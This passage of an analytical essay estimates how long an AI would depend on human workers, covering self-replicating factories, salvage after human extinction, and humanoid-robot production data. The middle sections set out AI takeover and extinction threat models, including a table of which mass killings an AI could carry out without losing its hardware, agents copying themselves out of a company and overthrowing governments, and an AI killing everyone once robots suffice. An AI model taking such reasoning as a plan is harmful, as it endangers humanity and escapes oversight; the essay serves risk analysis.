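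In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. Starting from a seed of about 100 tons, its machines would dig up lunar soil, extract metals, cast parts and assemble a second factory, using power from solar cells overhead. Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own parts and inputs that a system makes, so a system with 90% closure gets the other 10% from outside. The NASA team thought a lunar factory could make more than 90% of its own mass. Earth would supply the rest, and computer chips were an obvious candidate. The team compared these supplies to vitamins, which a body needs in small amounts and cannot make.

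If *c* is closure by mass, each ton of imports supports 1/(1 − *c*) tons of new machinery. That is 10 tons at 90% closure, 100 tons at 99% and 1,000 tons at 99.9%. The system can grow without imports only at 100% closure.

The last few percent of a factory's mass are the hardest for it to make because the lightest parts often have the longest supply chains. A finished chip weighs a few grams, but making it takes the whole chain of fabs, scanners and suppliers. Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may need further machines. A factory could therefore make 99% of its own mass and still be far from making the rest, which for an AI would include the chips it runs on.

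But a seed can start growing before it can make all of its own parts if it has a stock of the missing ones. Growth uses up the stock faster but also provides more robots to work on making replacements. The AI has until the stock runs out to become self-sufficient.

### Rebuilding from what people left behind

After a sudden human extinction, the world would resemble von Neumann's model more than NASA's Moon, because finished parts would be lying everywhere. Two participants in an online debate argued over an extreme version of this, in which everyone has died and an AI as able as von Neumann has only one chip to run on, connected to a solar panel, and two robots that it steers by remote control.

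The participant who proposed the case thinks the AI would eventually rebuild everything it needs. Its robots would search houses and data centers for chips and panels, and each chip they connected to a panel would run another copy of the AI. They would also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair each other. Dexterous hands would help but are not essential at first. Students have built crude remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal without fingers.

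The skeptic answered that the grid would collapse within days and the AI would have no electricity within two weeks. The skeptic had earlier guessed that AIs that took over without first automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and the easily reached resources would be gone.

In response to the objection about power, the proponent argued that a resourceful electrical engineer could rewire a home's solar panels to work without the grid, using car batteries and common parts. The skeptic then agreed that an AI with its own solar supply could rebuild supply chains from scratch, "painfully and slowly".

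Rough numbers support that concession. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load. Since solar panels average only a fraction of their rated output, running one GPU around the clock takes 3–5 kilowatts of panels, which fit on the roof of a house, plus batteries for the night. The assumption that a human-level AI fits on one chip is harder to defend, because the most capable models today run on groups of chips. If the AI needed a server with eight H100s, the server would draw around 10 kilowatts and require 40–70 kilowatts of panels. Two robots could still collect those panels from a neighborhood's roofs, but each extra copy of the AI would take them far more work.

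The robots are a weaker point. In a related discussion, another skeptic suspected that each generation of salvaged robots would be less reliable and less precise than the one that built it. If the first robot built three others before it wore out, and each generation built 20% fewer per robot than the last, the sixth generation would build slightly less than one robot each. The population would peak at about 26, then shrink. If the robots learned to build better ones instead, the population would keep growing. Two crude robots might well fail where ten thousand factory-made ones, with spare motors and a machine shop, would succeed.

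If each robot needed one chip, a population that began with a single robot would have to double about 27 times to use up 100 million salvaged chips. At one doubling every six months, that would take more than 13 years. Wear would shorten the time, though careful storage would help.

By then the AI would have to make new chips. The proponent argues that it could use a much simpler industry than the present one, which is designed to make huge numbers of chips cheaply. For example, electron-beam machines draw finer patterns than EUV scanners and are far easier to build. They are so slow that no company would fill square kilometers with them, but an AI without customers might. This is a good reason not to treat ASML's 5,000 suppliers as a minimum. However, electron beams replace only one step in making chips. The AI would also need pure silicon, clean chemicals, vacuum pumps and a way to find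 out why a batch had failed, and nobody has tried to run a whole chip industry this way.

The exchange doesn't change Cotra's definition, but it weakens the inference that an AI would certainly destroy itself by killing everyone before it was self-sufficient. The AI might still become self-sufficient using the robots, chips and power it had, and its chances would improve with every robot people had built beforehand.

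### Outliving everyone

Each threshold of independence allows different catastrophes. The pairings in the table are inferences from how the AI production stack works, and they assume that the AI wants its hardware to last.

| What the AI still needs from people | The worst it could do without losing its hardware |
|---|---|
| Tens of millions of workers, many of them skilled | Take over while industry keeps running, or cause mass deaths that leave the stack working |
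| Thousands of skilled workers | Take over and kill most people, if it spares those workers and the people they live on |
| Thousands of AI-directed workers | Kill nearly everyone and keep a captive workforce of almost any composition |
| Nothing, if it can rebuild from salvage in time | Kill everyone, at the risk of running out of chips or robots |
| Nothing (self-sufficient AI) | Kill everyone and go on growing |

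RAND's 2025 study of extinction dealt with the bottom of this table. Michael Vermeer, who led it, writes in Scientific American that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. The team examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

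They examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. Nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and neither fallout nor the darkened skies afterwards would kill all the survivors. They judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although isolated people might survive. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable land, but a deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale might not.

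The analysis only partly supported the hypothesis. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be immensely difficult but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need all four things on RAND's list, including the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. He thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because he considers the danger highly uncertain and people value the benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the worst greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research.

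For an AI that cannot manage without people, the near-extinction of humanity would be about as bad as extinction. Vermeer writes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But if AI production needs 50 million workers and the disease killed at random, the AI would lose its workforce. Only about 5,000 of those workers would survive, scattered across the world with no suppliers and no power.

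### Control first, extinction later

Critics of the RAND study object that it starts with extinction, when an AI could take control first and kill people later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death per 8,000 Dutch inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could use methods of killing that would be far too slow for a surprise attack. The critics also question the study's claim that a pathogen attack would require capable robots to be common, since an AI could hire or persuade people to help.

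The Dutch example is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests. The bombing ended a campaign by an army that had already overrun much of the country, and the occupation lasted only five years because other armies drove the Germans out. The takeover at issue here is irreversible, unlike that occupation, but if an AI controlled every major government, no outside army would be left to drive it out. The critics are right that extinction need not be quick, and an AI that rules for decades before it kills anyone does not need to be self-sufficient when it takes power.

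*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a social media post by David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British government programme on provably safe AI. In it, he expects an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years and human extinction in 10 to 20. He attributes the loss of control to economic competition, "psychological parasitism", or both. His ranges leave between 5 and 19 years in which people would be alive but no longer in charge. These ranges cover only the timing, and he has lowered his estimate of the probability of AI doom to 5%, for reasons he explains in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

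The "race" ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, follows the same order but moves faster. The AI first gains so much influence over the US government that a shutdown becomes very unlikely, and its remaining opponents lose credibility. The United States then builds robots quickly, believing that the AI is on its side. For about three months, the AI spreads factories and solar panels around the human population. In mid-2030, when there are enough robots, it decides that people are too much in the way, kills everyone with a biological weapon, and continues building. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes this part of the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025).

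Buterin objects that a world with such powerful technology would also have much better defenses, so a biological attack might not kill everyone. This objection is stronger against an early attack than against this one, because by 2030 the AI in the story has captured the government that would organize much of the defense. AI 2027 describes its scenario as one of many possible futures and includes another ending in which the United States slows down and brings in outside oversight. The race ending adds a case in which people build the robots that make the AI independent. Because the AI waits until they have done so, it never has to rebuild a civilization from salvage.

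Paul Christiano's recent warnings concern the earlier stage, when an AI takes power but still needs people. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, he said he sees a high risk of AI takeover within three years. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers it "something like a coin flip", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He hopes governments will slow development and reduce the risk.

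He defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tries to stop them is as ineffective as a private citizen taking on the US military. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if the planet became hard to live on. But his definition does not require any deaths. He says that even if everyone lived, people would no longer govern themselves.

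A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, will exist within a year on the present course (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These are one researcher's judgments, and he was not reporting the board's views (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

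Robots play little part in the route Christiano describes. In the summary given in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a swarm of AI agents inside an AI company takes control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then seize the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also expects such an AI to recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, people might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power.

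Every step of this could take place on hardware that people maintain. Christiano's figure of three years is therefore compatible with Cotra's view that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and even with Lee's much longer forecast. Lee's doubts about robot hands do not apply to a takeover of this kind, though his argument that an AI would struggle to win a war still does. After the takeover, the AIs would need millions of people to keep going to work, and if fear kept those people at home, the power could fail within weeks.

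### Mass harm without control

An AI can cause mass harm without ruling people or replacing their labor. RAND judged nuclear war unlikely to end the species, but such a war would still be among the worst events in history. An AI with access to dangerous systems might cause a similar catastrophe while pursuing a narrow goal or in a failed takeover attempt.

Dependence gives the AI a reason to avoid such harm only if the harm would disrupt its own supplies, and industry can keep producing despite a great deal of harm. The COVID-19 pandemic caused roughly 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, about one person in 500. Lockdowns and surging demand led to a chip shortage, yet manufacturers sold more chips in 2021 than in any earlier year. At that death rate, about one in five engineering teams of 100 people would lose a member. A nuclear exchange that destroyed Taiwan's fabs could kill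 fewer people than the pandemic did and disrupt a dependent AI's chip supply far more. An AI protecting only its hardware would try to prevent that war, but would have little reason to prevent another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

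## Which physical work machines can already do

To do without people, an AI would need machines to do all the physical work in the AI production stack. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that such machines will be fairly easy to build once AI can match people at cognitive work, a level he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, writes about economic growth rather than takeover.

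### What the machines would have to do

A task analysis from July 2026, part of a series of online essays on the "industrial explosion", estimates how much of the work needs a body. It starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into smelting aluminum. The analysis replaces each industry's workers with robots and chips at their estimated cost, then calculates which industries an economy would need if it existed mainly to build more of itself. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate the result. Robots don't need waiters, teachers or babysitters, so those jobs drop out and it doesn't matter here how hard they are to automate.

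The next step uses O*NET, a US database that divides each occupation into activities. The analysis weights each activity by the number of people who do it and sorts the activities by what a machine would need to do them. The last three rows of the table split the manual work, which makes up 33% of the total, into categories.

| Kind of work | Share of labor | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
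| Unnecessary, or possible from a computer | About 53% | No body |
| Driving vehicles and operating machines | 6% | Sensors and controls on the existing machine |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% | Robot arms, grippers and carts |
| Manual work outdoors, such as construction | About 11% | Rugged mobile machines, many of which nobody has built |
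| Installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | A body that can reach the fault, and often good hands |

These shares measure the amount of labor, not its difficulty, and the boundaries between categories are rough because factory workers also repair their machines. The evidence is most limited for outdoor work. Construction tasks look manageable in the analysis because the pieces are large and machines already supply the force, but this is an overall judgment rather than a task-by-task assessment.

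In a separate study of O*NET, Gao and Huang (2026) split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small actions and scored them for automation. Physical work with tools averaged 0.054, far below the 0.499 average for planning and design. The task analysis rates physical work as more automatable largely because it assumes AGI.

The analysis includes a guess that, even with AGI, today's machines couldn't do a few percent of tasks. Binder doesn't think these tasks would limit growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. That reasoning is sensible for an economy with people in it, but if everyone had died, the one task in 20 could stop production altogether unless robots found another way to do it.

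### Bodies and the software that controls them

The case for optimism about robots rests on teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance. If a robot can do a job with a person at the controls, its body is good enough for that job, and only the software is missing. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also used remote-controlled machines to perform surgery and build structures underwater. More recently, a remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used NEO, a household robot from 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry.

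Recent gains on existing robot bodies also suggest that control is the main problem. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure, an American robot maker, tested its humanoids on chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behavior. Figure ran the test itself, and the better model still failed almost half the time.

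In 2025 Benjie Holson, who had spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, published a list of manipulation tasks that he thought no robot could do yet. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated robots doing most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. As of July 2026, no robot had completed Holson's harder second list.

In her discussion with Lee, Cotra also leans towards thinking that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, an AI that became much better at controlling robots could get useful work from existing ones that people had dismissed as clumsy.

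Teleoperation is weaker evidence that robots can do heavy work than that they can do light work. Household robots do their chores slowly, and none of the demonstrations behind the task analysis shows them digging or using power tools. Industrial arms can lift more than two tons, but they are bolted to the floor. Combining that strength with mobility and a dexterous hand may be ordinary engineering, according to the analysis, but that work still has to be done. Short demonstrations also don't show how long a robot will last.

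### Touch, wear and repair

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the body is a serious obstacle to machines doing physical work. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and he argues that robot makers are trying to teach dexterity without collecting the touch data it depends on. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that billions of dollars of training will not fix this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". He expects plenty of robots called humanoids within fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models.

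The task analysis answers him with cases of people who manage without touch. People with anesthetized fingertips grip too hard and fumble, but they can still hold a full glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. The hooks slightly overstate the point, because their users can feel some of the force through the cable. Still, these cases show that intelligence can make up for a great deal of missing touch, provided the person can see what they are doing.

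Robot makers are also working on touch. In October 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi presented a hand with 1,500 touch-sensing points and 21 degrees of freedom (directions in which its joints can move). Engineers chose 21 after recording workers' hands during 1,827 procedures in Xiaomi's car factory and simulating different hand designs. Designs with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom gripped objects 15–38% more successfully than those with 6 to 15, and going to 23 or more added little. Each powered joint also adds weight, heat and another part that can fail, according to Gasgoo's *Opting Out of the Degrees of Freedom Race* (2026).

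Lee worries most about durability. He contrasts a prototype that runs for an hour or two per charge and needs repairs after a few days with a human body, which can work for decades and heals from cuts. A robot that had to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying. After visiting Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus, Lee wrote that such robots would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins slowed it down.

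This objection is partly about money, and an AI without human workers would weigh costs differently. Suppose each robot works 100 hours a week, breaks down once a week and takes another robot ten hours to fix. Repairs would use a tenth of all robot labor. No company would choose such a workforce over reliable employees, but an AI with no employees could accept it if the robots could make new elbow motors and do the repairs themselves. Poor durability is therefore a bigger problem for a small group of robots that depends on salvaged parts than for a large one with working factories.

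Routing cables remains an unsolved problem for machines, even with good software in prospect. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape wires, but none can assemble a complete wire harness, the branching bundle that connects the electrical parts of a car. Cables bend unpredictably, and nearly every harness is different. IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) reports a forecast that some carmaker may fully automate assembly by 2030, but lists harnesses and car interiors as jobs that humanoid robots will not master soon.

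The other is work done blind, such as joining a connector behind a flange or loosening a bolt inside a cabinet. A person with numb fingers can compensate by looking, but not when the part is hidden. Most of today's grippers have almost no sense of touch, so Brooks's argument is hardest to answer here. A robot could carry a small camera on its wrist, but the camera would have to fit into the gap along with the hand.

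### Robots in paid work

BMW has published some of the most detailed figures from a customer for humanoid robots. In 2025, Figure's robots placed sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds, as Torka of BMW reports in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*. He writes that they worked ten-hour shifts every weekday for ten months. But 1,250 hours is 125 such shifts, and ten months contain more than 200 weekdays, so the robots can't have worked a full shift every weekday.

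BMW did not keep these robots on permanently. *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, from the market-research firm New Market Pitch, lists forearm failures as Figure's main lesson from the pilot, which fits Lee's concern about wear. BMW has since tried a Figure robot on another job in Spartanburg, moving parts from containers into trolleys. In August 2026, BMW's logistics chief said of such robots that "they're still slower than humans" (quoted in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). BMW aims to have two humanoids in full production work at its Leipzig factory by the end of 2026, according to the Miami Herald.

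Among humanoid robots, Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has the best record of continuing paid work. It moved more than 100,000 plastic totes in about a year at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, which has endorsed Agility's figure. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary tried three Digits for a year and then ordered seven. At a bearing factory in South Carolina, Digit carries 25-pound baskets for two four-hour shifts a day while a contractor watches it. Up to April 2026, New Market Pitch found no humanoid that did more than one narrow job at a customer's site.

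Robots in Xiaomi's own car factory fitted self-tapping nuts successfully 98% of the time in July 2026, up from 90.2% four months earlier, and sorted flexible parts with 90% success (Clubic, *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine*, 2026). The nut-fitting cycle takes 76 seconds, so an eight-hour shift of about 380 cycles would include seven or eight failures. People still have to step in, according to Parolari's *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (2026).

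In November Xiaomi announced that its robot had completed its first full eight-hour shift, sorting car-console covers at one station. The robot met the day's production target and corrected its own errors, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026). Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) reports doubts about how much of the work in Xiaomi's video was autonomous. Such doubts are reasonable for any company demonstration, since remote operators still do much of the work in some pilots. For example, Sanctuary AI's robots at the Canadian car-parts maker Magna were mainly teleoperated.

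Much of the recent growth in humanoid deployments has come from entertainment and public venues. The Chinese company AgiBot measures its robots' work by multiplying the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a person's. Of the sites it has counted, a theme park with 300 performing robots scored highest, at 33,480, or about 112 human-equivalent hours per robot. Hu (2026), in *给机器人算“绩效”*, reports that AgiBot began with one employee supervising each robot, now has one for every three, and wants one for every ten by the end of the year. Its president said robots will never pay off if every one sold needs its own supervisor.

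GXO wants up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoid robots over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). At the start of 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that the Optimus robots in Tesla's factories were there mainly to learn, not to do productive work (IIoT World, *Humanoid Robots Built 30,000 BMWs*).

Specialised machines are further along than humanoids. Amazon has more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses, and many now move freely among the workers. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten American cities. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the New York Times, as quoted by Carscoops, that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Slow progress on humanoids would matter less to an AI trying to do without people if specialised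 machines could do the same work. Lee objects that specialised machines leave gaps between them, which people usually fill.

Some limits on today's robots exist only because people are nearby. An ordinary industrial robot stands still when somebody presses its emergency stop, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto a worker. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Revealing Humanoid Robots*, companies therefore tend to use humanoids where no people are present. An AI that had killed everyone could ignore this problem, so robots could do more in an empty factory than today's deployments suggest. However, human supervisors currently deal with jams and breakdowns, so these deployments may also make robots look more capable than they would be on their own.

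### Fabs, data centers, power plants and mines

Operators rarely publish figures on how automated their sites are, but the general division of labor is well known.

Modern chip fabs need few people for routine production. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed pods of wafers between machines, which load and process the wafers themselves. People open the machines to clean chambers and replace worn parts, and work out why a process has drifted. Lee guesses that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people largely because machines need fixing.

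Humanoid robots are only starting to enter chip plants. In early 2027, GlobalFoundries will become the first chipmaker to test Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le robot humanoïde Atlas de Boston Dynamics sera testé dans une usine* (2026). GlobalFoundries does not make the most advanced chips. Texas Instruments bought humanoids from the Chinese company UBTech for its chip plants in 2025, but New Market Pitch found no figures for what the robots did there.

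Data centers run for long periods without anyone touching most of the servers. In a test that began in 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed capsule of 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years without maintenance. By Microsoft's count, the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land, perhaps because dry nitrogen filled the capsule and nobody bumped into the equipment. But the capsule got its power from shore, and its racks ran much cooler than those in today's AI data centers. The test also did not show that robots can replace failed servers, though this is among the easier repairs because technicians usually pull out the whole unit and fix or scrap it elsewhere.

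In power generation, control is far more automated than repair. Operators run many wind farms remotely, and some companies send four-legged robots around substations to read gauges and look for hot spots. People still overhaul turbines, clear fallen trees and climb towers to mend lines. A nuclear plant brings in hundreds of extra workers when it shuts down to refuel, usually every 18 to 24 months. Building solar farms may be easier to automate, since autonomous machines can already drive piles into the ground.

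Some mines already haul ore with driverless vehicles, without needing general-purpose robots. Komatsu and Caterpillar sell haul trucks that drive themselves, and Rio Tinto oversees driverless trucks and trains in northwestern Australia from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. Mechanics still travel to the mines to service the trucks and change tires taller than a person. Underground mines are harder to automate because they are cramped and keep changing shape as miners dig.

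### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even a robot with perfect dexterity would need to know what to do. Lee guesses that restarting the fabs without their workers might take decades, because the workers have tacit knowledge, meaning skill they never wrote down. He imagines thousands of people in Taiwan who each know, for instance, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem.

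Cotra replies that AI companies and chipmakers could train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She adds that AI systems could instead become good enough at learning to recover the knowledge themselves, by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

Lee asks why training an AI to replace fab workers would be so profitable, since a fab might save some salaries without making chips much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet demand for AI chips. Lee accepts that more fabs would be profitable, so Cotra's training argument is fairly strong for fabs. It is weaker for their obscure suppliers, because companies have less incentive to train an AI on each job there, as interviewer Clara Collier points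 out. An AI could know everything about TSMC's process and still lack a valve that one small firm knows how to make. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover these jobs, which again depends on her claim about fast learning.

An AI trying to restart the fabs by trial and error would have some advantages over people, because one copy could pass on what it learned to all the others and millions of copies could study the same fault. But they could not make the physical process run faster. A leading-edge wafer spends around three months in a fab, so ten full production runs, each designed from the results of the last, would take two and a half years. Engineers shorten this by testing a few steps at a time, and an AI with enough equipment could run many tests at once. Samsung has had trouble matching TSMC with the same scanners, which suggests that finding the right process is hard even for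 people with decades of experience.

### The work likely to need people longest

Machines will probably take over common, visible and repetitive tasks first. The last tasks they take over will probably be repairs of rare faults in cramped spaces where little can be seen, especially on old equipment designed for human arms. For example, a technician repairing an old substation may have to find an undocumented cable, reach behind a panel and judge by feel whether a connector has seated. To do the same job, a robot would need good software, a suitable body and knowledge of that particular site.

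Companies can also redesign equipment so that this work isn't needed. Engineers can put guide pins on parts so that they line up without anyone feeling for the right position, and factories can assemble whole electrical rooms before delivery. Nvidia packs the more than 5,000 copper cables in one of its AI server racks into ready-made cartridges, so nobody has to route them individually in the data center. An AI could replace an awkward old machine with one that robots can service. Redesign works best for things that factories make in large numbers, such as servers, batteries and solar panels.

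Chipmaking equipment is harder to redesign in this way. ASML ships only a few dozen EUV scanners a year, so it has much less reason than a carmaker to automate assembly. Each scanner contains extensive wiring and precise optics, and specialists spend months adjusting it during installation. An AI could replace the old grid by powering its data centers with solar panels, but it would eventually need new chips. The technicians who build and repair these machines, and the workers at the small suppliers that make their parts, are therefore likely to be among the last people an AI still depends on.

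## How long the dependence could last

AI systems will need human labor until engineers design robots that can do the work, factories make enough of them, and companies deploy them throughout the AI production stack. The design work is unfinished. Even if a good enough robot went on sale tomorrow, AI systems would still need people while factories made millions of copies and technicians installed them. Estimates of how long that would take range from a few years to several decades.

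### Robot production today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière wrote it for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The doubling times in the table are for yearly production, not for the number of robots in use. The last column assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027.

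| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production | Yearly production by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from wartime growth rates alone |
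| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Humanoid production has the shortest doubling time, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend. Production started from a tiny number of robots, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because companies already use them for inspection and security.

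Humanoid production has grown almost as fast since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and forecasts more than 50,000 for the year. The firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Going from 16,000 in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months.

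Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one count of 19,100 for the first half and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a count of over 40,000 from a Chinese industry committee. The highest count is about twice the lowest, but growth at the present rate would cover that difference in only about seven months.

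How the robots are used matters more. According to Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year, over 60% went into entertainment, data collection and research, 13% into manufacturing, and 5% into warehouses and logistics. That is about 4,000 robots for industrial work.

Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous, but their number is growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years.

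### How fast factories could respond

Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies to see how a jump in demand might affect production growth. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the yearly growth factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the cases most like robotics, the growth factor after the jump in demand was 1.4 to 2.2 times the factor before it.

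They then apply this to humanoids, assuming that the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year. A nine-month doubling time is 2.5-fold growth a year, and a wartime acceleration would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, production would be between 9 and 34 million a year, which they round to 10–30 million.

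This calculation assumes that the factories and parts can be supplied. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think robot factories in China could take six to nine months with unlimited funding. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting a car plant takes only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. An AI that wanted to replace its human workers with robots would first need about 40,000 additional people to build these factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

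The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. Planetary reducers are one of the three main kinds. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, and each humanoid in the study's parts list uses six. If robot makers bought the whole supply, they could build 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. Most other parts are plentiful. For example, building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of current camera production.

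Unlike chips, reducers don't need clean rooms or nanometer precision, so suppliers can expand. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped. The humanoid range in the table is lower than 10–30 million because they allow for the time needed for new factories and parts. Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require unusually good luck and probably simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators (powered joints) per hand, and hands that complex could triple the number of reducers a robot needs.

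For the whole range, Denain and Rivière assume, but do not predict, that robots become very useful by the end of 2027. They also assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, leaving out robots that build other robots and superintelligent AI that directs the work, both of which could speed it up.

Market researchers expect much lower production. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026). If shipments grew steadily between those years and each robot lasted three years, about 6 million humanoids would be in use at the end of 2035. The AI production stack would therefore still need most of its human workers in ten years, unless robots suddenly became far more capable or specialised machines replaced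 the workers.

### When robots could match 30 million workers

Suppose that the minimum workforce is 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. Suppose also that every humanoid robot made after 2027 can replace a worker and goes into the AI production stack. Production rises smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 2 million, 7.5 million or 15 million a year at the end of 2030. The first two values are within the ranges in Epoch AI's study, and the third is at the upper limit. After 2030, production doubles every year, which is slower than its growth from 2027 to 2030 in all three cases.

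The number of working robots is the number that factories made within one robot lifetime. For a lifetime of *L* years and yearly production *P* that doubles every year, this is:

stock = *P* × (1 − 2^(−*L*)) / ln 2

If robots last three years, the stock is 1.26 times yearly production, so a stock of 30 million requires production of about 24 million a year. Starting from 2 million a year at the end of 2030, production has to grow about 12-fold, which takes 3.6 years at one doubling a year. The stock reaches 30 million in 2034.

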